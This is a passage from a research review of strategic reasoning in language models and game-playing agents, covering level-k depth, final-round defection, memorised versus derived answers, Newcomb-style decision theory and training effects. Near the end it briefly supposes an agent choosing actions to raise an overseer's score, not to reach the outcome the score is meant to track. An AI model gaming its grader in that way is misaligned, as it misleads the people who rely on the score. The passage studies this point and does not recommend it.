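| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When given a description, three of the four models were right most of the time in every game. A model that kept subtracting 3 in the ring game would have been right at only three of the nine levels, or 33%. Scores of 71% to 87% are therefore good evidence that these models worked through the steps.

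Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse, but nearly always came within one level of the correct reply. Beyond level 4, it tended to play one level too low. For example, when a level-5 opponent asks for 60 in the 11–20 game, the correct reply is 58, but a player one level short also asks for 60. Zhang and Sarkar found from Sonnet's written reasoning that it nearly always calculated the best response correctly at each step, but took too few steps. Its stated prediction of the opponent's move was too low by the same number of levels, so its actions matched its beliefs.

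The wording of the prompts complicates this finding. The prompts described opponents at levels 0 to 3 in words, such as "a basic strategic thinker", and gave a level number only from level 4 upwards. Sonnet's errors begin where the wording changes, so they may come from a misreading of "Level 5" rather than a limit on how far Sonnet could reason.

### Replying to a record with mistakes in it

When the models had only past moves to work from, their accuracy stayed above 80% in the 11–20 game but fell to between 10% and 18% in the auction and below 3% in the Nash demand game.

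Part of this drop may come from the scoring. Zhang and Sarkar generated the past moves with a noisy rule like McKelvey and Palfrey's, so the records contained mistakes. But they scored each reply as if the opponent never made any. Their formula can be used to calculate what a reply would earn on average against opponents that play as the records show.

| Game | Opponent's level | Scored as correct | Average payoff | A better reply | Average payoff |
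|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash demand | 1 | 18 | 5.9 | 15 | 10.5 |
| All-pay auction | 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 3 | 8.1 |
| Modified 11–20 | 9 | 50 | 68.3 | 70 | 70.0 |

In the Nash demand game, a level-1 opponent demands 19 only 41% of the time and usually demands less. A demand of 18 undercuts only a demand of 19, while 15 also undercuts 16, 17 and 18. A model that learned the opponent's pattern of demands from the record and replied well would score zero.

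The models' errors fit this explanation. In the auction, they came within one level of the scored reply in 78% to 90% of trials, as they would if they bid slightly more to allow for mistakes. Against the level-9 opponent in the 11–20 game, they asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to level 0, but 70 earns more against that record than the reply they counted as correct. The low scores show that the models didn't apply the level-k rule exactly, but the models may still have anticipated these opponents quite well.

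Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether the models wrote about what the opponent expected them to do. When given only past moves, Sonnet wrote such reasoning in 6% of trials and DeepSeek in 66%. All four models were more accurate in trials with this reasoning than in trials without it. Sonnet's accuracy was 40% with it and 19% without, and Gemma's was 21% and 16%. The scoring affects this comparison too, because a model reaches the level-k answer by thinking about the opponent's expectations.

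### Earlier estimates of depth

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) found much shallower reasoning in an earlier generation of models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-max. Pairs of models played 15 games, 11 of them randomly generated, for 30 rounds each. Liu and colleagues then fitted level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to the choices. The average depth was between 0.66 and 1.13 steps under level-k and between 0.44 and 1.25 under the cognitive hierarchy. Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate for people, 0.70 to 0.76 steps, falls within both ranges, though it comes from different games.

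The models had to answer with a single number, so they could not write out any steps. When the models could see the results of earlier rounds, the level-k estimates rose to between 1.03 and 1.54. When each model could instead discuss each choice with a copy of itself acting as an adviser, the estimates fell for five of the six models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the advice made the models more cooperative.

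This suggests another problem with the measure. In the prisoner's dilemma, a level-k player cooperates only if it is at level 0 or makes a mistake, so the fit treats every cooperative move as a sign of shallow reasoning. But the models were told in the prompt that they would play 30 rounds, and a player may cooperate in a long game because it has thought about how its partner will respond.

In the guessing game, models seem to reason further than people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a single-author working draft, summarises an experiment from *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko et al., 2025). When asked to guess two thirds of the average, frontier models guessed around 18, while people guessed around 37. A guess of 18 falls between level 2 and level 3, but a level-2 guess would do better against people, as in Nagel's groups.

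A low guess may therefore be a poor forecast of what other people will guess. It may still be reasonable if the model expects to play against other models or remembers that the equilibrium is 0. One way to test how well models anticipate people is to have them play against recorded human guesses, as *BehaviorBench* (2026) does.

Teo's own tests used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Guesses mostly fell as the models got larger, but the largest model guessed 44.4 almost every time, regardless of temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). On the usual scale, 44.4 is between level 0 and level 1. It is also the highest guess left after two rounds of the elimination argument, so it could come from almost no strategic reasoning or from two steps of it.

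Each Qwen model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, while people's guesses are spread over several levels. Raising the temperature only widened the spread around the same number. In a group of copies of the largest model, the average would be 44.4 and the winning number 29.6, so any copy could win by guessing lower.

### Repeated games and a known ending

Repeated games test whether models adjust to what a partner does. Elif Akata and colleagues studied this in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025). According to Teo's summary, a capable model did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but failed to coordinate in the battle of the sexes. The difference makes sense because a player must predict what its partner will choose in order to coordinate, but not in order to defect.

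A known last round provides a sharper test. If two players know that their prisoner's dilemma ends after ten rounds, neither can lose future cooperation by defecting in round 10, so both should defect. Their choices in round 9 then can't affect round 10, so they should defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs used here. The prompt stated the number of rounds. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the final round of the cooperation games, and how often they cooperated after each kind of move by their partner.

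| Model | In round 10 | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 92% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 63% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | 2% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate was 87% in round 1 and stayed above 54% through round 9, then dropped to 0 in round 10. In similar experiments, people still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Full backward induction would mean defecting from the first round, but Gemini's pattern earns more against some partners. Against tit-for-tat, for example, cooperating in round 9 and defecting in round 10 earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting in both earns 5 + 1 = 6. Gemini's written reasoning also changed, from frequent mentions of trust and reputation to words such as "strategic" and "defect". A memorised rule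 to defect at the end could produce the same result, so this doesn't prove that the model worked out for itself that it should defect in the last round.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in round 1 but only 57% of the time in the last round. This fall may be a partial response to the game ending, but reciprocity alone could explain it. If its partners had cooperated in 59% of ninth rounds, the rates in the table would give exactly 57%. Affonso suggests that Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, since their reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, but adds that they may not apply backward induction to these games.

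Teo found that Qwen 2.5 models did not reduce their contributions in the last round of a public goods game. In groups of four, each player has 20 tokens a round and can put any number into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so contributing one costs the giver 0.6 but raises the group's total by 0.6. In the human data Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. Even when the prompt identified the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature setting.

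The same model did respond to how the game would end, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue after any round than when it had a fixed length. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a level of cooperation that suits the type of game, then maintains it without working back from the last round.

Only some of Affonso's models switched to defecting in the last round, though Teo describes the models in general as doing so and suggests that the cause is their greater capability. The Claude models that kept cooperating were among the most capable in the study, so developer and training must matter too.

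The two studies also differ in design. Affonso's models chose between two actions with one partner, while Teo's chose an amount in groups of four copies of the same model. Affonso's frontier models played only against fixed strategies, which don't anticipate the ending, so the models had no reason to defect early. Running both sets of models on both games would show which differences matter.

### Remembering a game or working it out

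Affonso found that all 25 models came fairly close to theoretical benchmarks in matching pennies, auctions and guessing games. These games appear throughout the textbooks that language models train on, so a model might reproduce the answers without being able to derive them.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on unnamed zero-sum games with random payoffs, to rule out memory. The model had to write a mixed strategy for each player. An answer counted as correct if the two players could gain, on average, less than a tenth of the game's payoff range by switching strategies. Nie and colleagues scored the best of the model's four attempts at each game.

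| Method | Two actions each | Three actions each | Five actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Always mixing equally | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Single action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on solved games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

Before training, the model did much worse than a simple rule that never randomises. Showing it three solved examples lowered its success on the smallest games from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues think this suggests that it matches games to templates. They say it answers textbook games perfectly but don't report the scores, so it is unclear how much worse it does on unfamiliar games.

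The trained version had seen only games with two or three actions, so it must have learned something more general than a list of answers. It also solved 95% of games built by giving each player in a three-action game nine extra actions that elimination would remove. It almost always failed on ordinary random games with 12 actions per player. It had apparently learned to delete dominated actions, as in Bernheim's procedure, but couldn't solve large games that this didn't simplify.

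These results are for one small model. Zhang and Sarkar's results for larger models are more encouraging. Three of their four models usually chose the correct reply when they had a description of the opponent, even though the ring game had never been published before and the changes to the 11–20 game made its standard answer wrong.

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) altered the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. In some versions they renamed the actions but kept the payoffs. For example, they called the moves in the prisoner's dilemma "stag" and "hare", or let scissors beat rock. The stronger models coped well, but Mistral Large became less consistent and took longer to adapt to its opponent.

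The models had more trouble when the payoffs changed. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, paper's win over rock was worth 3 points instead of 1. Many models kept playing all three actions about equally often, as in the standard game. A model that does this would lose an average of 0.67 points a round to an opponent that always plays paper, or 16 points over the 24 rounds.

To adjust correctly now that paper scores more, a player must anticipate how others will respond. In the new equilibrium, players choose scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, because scissors beats paper and avoids the larger loss. A player that moves towards paper is best-responding to an opponent who still plays all three equally, while one that moves towards scissors has anticipated that response. Georgousis and colleagues count any move towards higher-scoring actions as adaptation, which doesn't distinguish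 between these two players. Total points don't distinguish between them either, since two players who make the same mistake still average 0 against each other.

When Georgousis and colleagues replaced the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma with those of a stag hunt, most models cooperated more. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 stayed cautious and often missed the better equilibrium. They had also defected more than the other models in the original game, so they may have carried over a habit. But caution can also be sensible in a stag hunt if a player doubts that its partner will cooperate.

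*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) changes the rules of familiar games so that the usual answer earns fewer points. In its version of the ultimatum game, a player who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing, so accepting any positive offer, as is usually advised, earns less than rejecting when the offer is below 40. The study presents every model with fixed offers from 10 to 50, which ensures that each model faces some offers for which the usual answer is wrong. In the 11–20 game, the bonus goes to a player who asks for more than the other player, instead of less. The study classifies each model's choices as following the payoffs, following the usual answer, or mixed.

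Changing games one by one like this can test only a few situations at a time. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) generates new games automatically, partly because as models improve, they may soon score near the maximum on any fixed set.

### From one model to the next

In Affonso's results, cooperation rates varied widely even among models from the same developer, so a forecast of how one model plays may not hold for the model that replaces it.

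| Developer | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50%, GPT-4.1 Mini 39%, GPT-4.1 Nano 15%, GPT-5 Mini 6%, GPT-5 Nano 2%, GPT-5.4 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29% (27% with thinking), Gemini 3 Flash 57%, Gemini 3 Pro 56% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39% to 40%, with and without thinking; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 69% to 72% |

Some of this variation comes from size. GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than the smaller GPT-5 models, and Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than Haiku. The comparison is uneven, though, because the nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and opponent, while the other 16 also played one another. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less if its opponents defect more, so different opponents may explain part of the gap.

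The changes between versions of the smaller models are harder to explain this way, since those models all faced the same opponents. Cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. An agent that had learned to rely on GPT-4o Mini's cooperation would therefore have done badly if it kept the same forecast after its opponent was upgraded to GPT-5 Mini.

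## Whether a decision rule can specify what a trained agent does

Saying that a trained agent follows a decision rule can mean that the rule summarises the agent's past play, predicts its play in new games, or determines its choices because a designer built the rule in. GPT-4o Mini's 50% cooperation rate accurately summarised its play but did not predict how GPT-5 Mini would play.

A researcher might claim that a rule summarizes an agent's past choices, predicts new ones, or determines them, and each claim needs different evidence. A summary only has to fit the recorded choices. A prediction has to fit choices in games that the researcher didn't use to select the rule, ideally games in which rival rules recommend different actions. To show that a rule determines an agent's choices, the researcher has to examine how the agent produces them and check that changing the rule changes the choices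 as expected.

A decision rule can match an agent's overall action frequencies perfectly and still misdescribe how the agent chooses. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six language models play versions of matching pennies. In the symmetric version, Gemma 4 in the row role chose each action half the time, as in equilibrium. But it chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts. "Toss a fair coin" and "take the first option" fit the overall frequency equally well, but the coin rule fails when the two listing orders are analyzed separately.

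A rule that summarises an agent's play well may also stop working when something irrelevant to the payoffs changes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) fitted simple rules to models' play under identical payoffs in several languages. "Always defect" was most common with Arabic prompts. English and Chinese prompts tended to produce "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that went well and otherwise changes it.

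### Rules built into the program

Some programs run an explicit decision rule each time they move. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm (2019) built to play six-player poker, first learned through self-play. After each simulated hand, it updated its regret for each alternative action and made high-regret actions more likely. Eight days of training on one 64-core server produced a strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint.

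In a real match, Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first betting round and then searches for a better strategy in its current situation. The search can't look ahead to the end of the game, so Pluribus has to estimate what happens later. For this estimate, it assumes that each player may continue with any of four strategies: the blueprint, or a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. If it assumed that opponents would play one fixed strategy, it could choose a strategy that is easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a search that assumes the opponent will play each move equally often rates always playing rock as highly as any other strategy, although an opponent who switches to paper would then win every time.

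The search rule is explicit, but the results of the search depend on what Pluribus learned in self-play, because all four continuations come from the blueprint. The rule also has no general guarantee in this game. Self-play of this kind approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but not always with more players. Brown and Sandholm add that an equilibrium might not be worth playing. In their example, players choose points on a ring and each wants to be far from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but players who independently calculate one will probably not end up evenly spaced.

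Brown and Sandholm designed their poker program, Pluribus, to beat strong human players rather than to reach an equilibrium. Facebook reported that it won about $5 a hand, if each chip is worth a dollar. The evidence that its decision rule works comes from these results rather than from a theorem.

Cicero applied a similar division of labour to Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate in ordinary language before they move. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). As Meta explains, Cicero first predicts every player's moves from the conversations, along with what the others expect Cicero to do. A planning algorithm called piKL then looks for moves with higher expected value while staying close to those predictions. In its simplest form, the rule is

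π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the learned probability of move a, Q(a) is its expected value given the others' predicted moves, and λ sets how strongly the rule holds to the learned probabilities.

Suppose attacking is worth 2, supporting a neighbour is worth 1, and λ = 1. The agent attacks 23% of the time if the learned model gives attacking a probability of 0.1, and 73% of the time if the model gives it 0.5. Knowing the rule and the values is therefore not enough to predict the move. Q also depends on the learned predictions of the other players' moves, so an error in those predictions can change the choice too.

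The planning rule had less control over what Cicero wrote. USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* reports that Diplomacy experts rated about 10% of its messages as inconsistent with its plan or the state of the game.

Later methods, including the negotiation method described earlier, also combine an explicit rule with learned predictions. Weis and colleagues' predictive policy improvement uses nearly the same formula as piKL, then trains the network on the resulting games. The network's predictions thus come to include the formula's adjustment, so someone reading the code can no longer separate the adjustment from the predictions.

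### Rules written into the prompt

A designer can also impose a rule through the instructions and the order of calls to a language model. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, did this for level-k reasoning. To choose a move at level k, their program starts a new session for each opponent to predict that opponent's move at level k − 1. Each of those predictions uses predictions of everyone else's moves at level k − 2, and so on down to level 1, where the model answers from only the rules and the history of play. With five players, a move takes one call at level 1, five at level 2 and 21 at level 3 if the program reuses no answers.

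Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 against four opponents in a game where each player tries to guess 0.8 times the average guess. Across seven kinds of opponent, GPT-4 won an average of 65% of rounds with the level-2 method, 40% with a prompt that asked it to predict its opponents once, and 16% with a plain prompt. In an auction for water during a drought, agents using the method survived an average of 9.0 of 10 rounds, compared with 6.5 for the plain prompt. In negotiations, they won 59% of the time, compared with 39%. The method did not significantly improve GPT-4o's performance in a set of harder social scenarios.

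The prompt added roughly the right number of steps, but the starting point was the model's own answer. Plain GPT-4 had an estimated depth of 0.25 steps, which corresponds to a guess of about 47. The best reply to four players guessing 47 is a little below 0.8 × 47 = 38, and guesses under the level-2 method averaged 38.4. Another step should give about 31, and the level-3 guess was 32.8. A model that started at 20 would produce different guesses with the same prompt.

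More steps of reasoning didn't always help. Against plain GPT-4, the level-3 method won 77% of rounds and the level-2 method won 82%. Against level-2 opponents, level 3 won 60% and level 2 won 52%. Someone who uses this method still has to estimate how far the opponents reason.

Foster tested a simpler instruction, which was to choose one action with a stated probability and otherwise choose the other. Without a tool, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always took the likelier action when they reasoned first and the probabilities were unequal, so if told to choose an action two thirds of the time, they chose it every time. Showing models their past choices led several to alternate or fill quotas instead of randomising.

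A tool that returned random numbers largely solved this problem. Each model's average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what perfect randomisation would produce by chance. A prompt can therefore specify a mixed strategy fairly well if it states the probabilities and the model has a source of randomness. But in matching pennies, where the models had to choose their own strategy, some ignored the tool. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when the payoffs were asymmetric.

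### What training settles on

When nobody writes a decision rule into an agent, one can ask which policies its training could produce. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions. For example, other drivers might cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know that cars of its type are cautious.

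The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone, or the closed box plus an open one worth 5. A predictor knows the agent's policy, but not the result of any random draw. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the predictor puts 10 in the closed box with probability p and otherwise leaves it empty. On average, taking one box is worth 10p and taking both is worth 10p + 5.

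| Probability of taking one box | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The best policy is always to take one box, although taking both is worth 5 more in every row. A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Here the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which has the lowest average reward in the table.

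Value-based learners, such as the Q-learning programs in the pricing experiments, estimate what each action earns and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner settles on a policy, still tries every action occasionally, and ends up with accurate estimates. If the policy used an action that was worse than another, the better action would have a higher estimate and the learner would shift toward it. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, which rules out the best policy in Newcomb's problem.

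If an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent that draws its action from the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly the ones that form a Nash equilibrium with themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a policy that cooperates with probability p earns 1 + 3p − p² on average, which is highest when it always cooperates. But if the opponent's p is held fixed, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating, so the only ratifiable policy is to always defect.

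Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for occasional exploration, never mixes equally, so it can't converge. Softmax learners, whose probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with its estimated value, can reach some mixed policies. But Bell and colleagues built a three-action problem in which softmax learners move away from the only ratifiable policy when they come near it.

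The type of learner alone doesn't determine which choice it learns. Suppose the predictor instead forecasts the agent's actual choice and is right 90% of the time. Taking one box then earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6, so the same learner learns to take one box. It appears to follow causal decision theory in one environment and evidential decision theory in the other, because its rewards depended on its actions in different ways. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) suggests comparing whole policies instead of actions for problems of this kind. In the table, that comparison favours taking one box.

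A recent experiment shows a similar pressure on a language model. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes training Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator −1. The experimenters sampled 16 answers to each prompt, graded each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced the answers with above-average grades.

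Suppose eight of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperator faces seven cooperators and eight defectors, so its grade is (7 − 8)/15 = −0.07. A defector's grade is (8 × 2)/15 = 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more likely, although each answer would get 1 if all 16 cooperated. When all 16 cooperate, their grades are equal, so training reinforces none of them.

The training also made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On 130 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, Kimi switched 24 times from an answer that only evidential decision theory supports to one that only causal decision theory supports, and twice in the other direction. The experimenters designed the training to make this effect easy to observe, so its size may be very different in ordinary training.

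### Stated theories and actual choices

Those 130 questions come from DTBench, a question set written mostly by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, DTBench has another 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as questions about what a given theory recommends in a given case. Separating the two kinds of question lets researchers distinguish a model that prefers evidential answers from one that can't work out what causal theory implies.

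*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* recounts that Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that models that scored better on the factual questions were also more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic found a similar trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. This correlation doesn't show that any model applies evidential decision theory. Emery Cooper looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. On 13 of them, evidential and functional decision theory recommend the same answer, so Opus was not departing from evidential decision theory to follow functional decision theory.

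In the Smoking Lesion, another problem that helps separate the theories, a gene causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, but smoking itself does no harm. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. A simple version of evidential theory recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of having the gene. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that leading models in early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke. That combination rules out causal theory and the simple evidential theory. It fits functional decision theory, but also a more careful evidential theory in which the agent's liking for smoking already reveals the gene, so the act adds no further evidence. It would equally fit a model that had learned the popular answer to each puzzle.

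A model's answers about its decision theory also depend on the question. After training, Kimi answered in 18 of 20 samples that cooperating with a twin was irrational, up from none before training. When the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users often defend such cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, Kimi still answered no all 20 times.

Kundu and colleagues compared models' reasoning with their choices in the prisoner's dilemma. As the stated similarity between the players rose, models more often argued that similar reasoners would choose alike, in up to 96% of their reasoning. They nearly always mentioned their own payoff and rarely the total payoff. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, and its reasoning matched that choice. Changing the payoffs shifted models' choices roughly as Kundu and colleagues' similarity equilibrium predicts,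 and the match was closer when models reasoned for longer. This match across different payoffs is better evidence for a rule than a match in a single game.

Other changes had effects that the equilibrium doesn't predict. Some models cooperated much less when the score measured how different the players were instead of how similar. An agent that treated the score as a probability of matching would see "80% similar" and "20% different" as the same information.

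Models can also calculate what a rule prescribes and then not do it. Foster read a random sample of replies from the asymmetric versions of matching pennies. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium mixture, then gave a reason for choosing a single action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports a similar gap in smaller open models. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read facts about the opponent from the models' internal activity. In most tests, these readings were more accurate than what the models said when asked. A player that best-responded to the readings would have earned more than the models did in about 95% of games.

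### Whether competition narrows the possibilities

The general argument against specifying an agent by a rule is that too many rules fit any finite record of its behavior. A deterministic strategy for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma must specify a move for every possible sequence of the partner's earlier moves, or 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations. One complete game shows the agent's move in only ten of them, so 2¹⁰¹³ strategies fit the record. A researcher can prefer the simplest, but a rule that seems simple to the researcher may not be simple to implement in a network with billions of weights.

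Training doesn't settle which decision rule an agent follows, because it rewards outcomes and leaves open how the agent reaches them. Even if the agent's rule were known, it might not determine the agent's choice. Oesterheld (2019) points out that an agent working for an overseer's score is guided by two decision theories, its own and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. Suppose an overseer in Newcomb's problem sees the agent's choice, but not the contents of the box, and scores the choice by evidential decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory would take one box, since doing so causes a higher score.

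One reply is that competition removes most of these possibilities. If an agent follows a rule that others can exploit, it loses to them, and its developer retrains or replaces it. The argument is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where only a minimax strategy is safe against every opponent. Affonso's results seem to support it, since the models differed much less in how they played competitive games than in how often they cooperated.

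Foster's experiment is a harder test. In the asymmetric game, the row player's prize for matching on one action, top, rises to as much as 8, while all other prizes stay at 1 or 2. In equilibrium, the row player still chooses top half the time, because its mixture must keep the column player indifferent. At the highest prize, all six models chose top in at least 95% of replies when they reasoned without a tool, and people in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time. A column player who expects top every time can earn 2 instead of its equilibrium payoff of 1.5.

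When the models had the random-number tool, an opponent who studied half of a model's replies could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster found no clear gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which used the tool in most decisions. Competition had evidently not removed exploitable play from widely available models by late 2026. It may still be able to, because the developers may never have trained these models against opponents that punish this mistake. Foster's results also raise a doubt about the apparent agreement in Affonso's competitive games. Affonso randomised the option labels, so a model that always preferred one label would appear to mix its actions.

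Even when competition narrows the possible rules, which one survives depends on how agents meet. Kimi's training rewarded answers that did better than others in the same group, which led to defection, whereas Weis and colleagues' mixture of learners and simple strategies led to cooperation.

Several policies may also survive competition. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Bell and colleagues' theorem allows a learner whose opponent follows the same policy to settle on always choosing A, always choosing B, or choosing A with probability 1/3. Two agents that have settled on B earn half as much as they could, but neither gains by switching alone.
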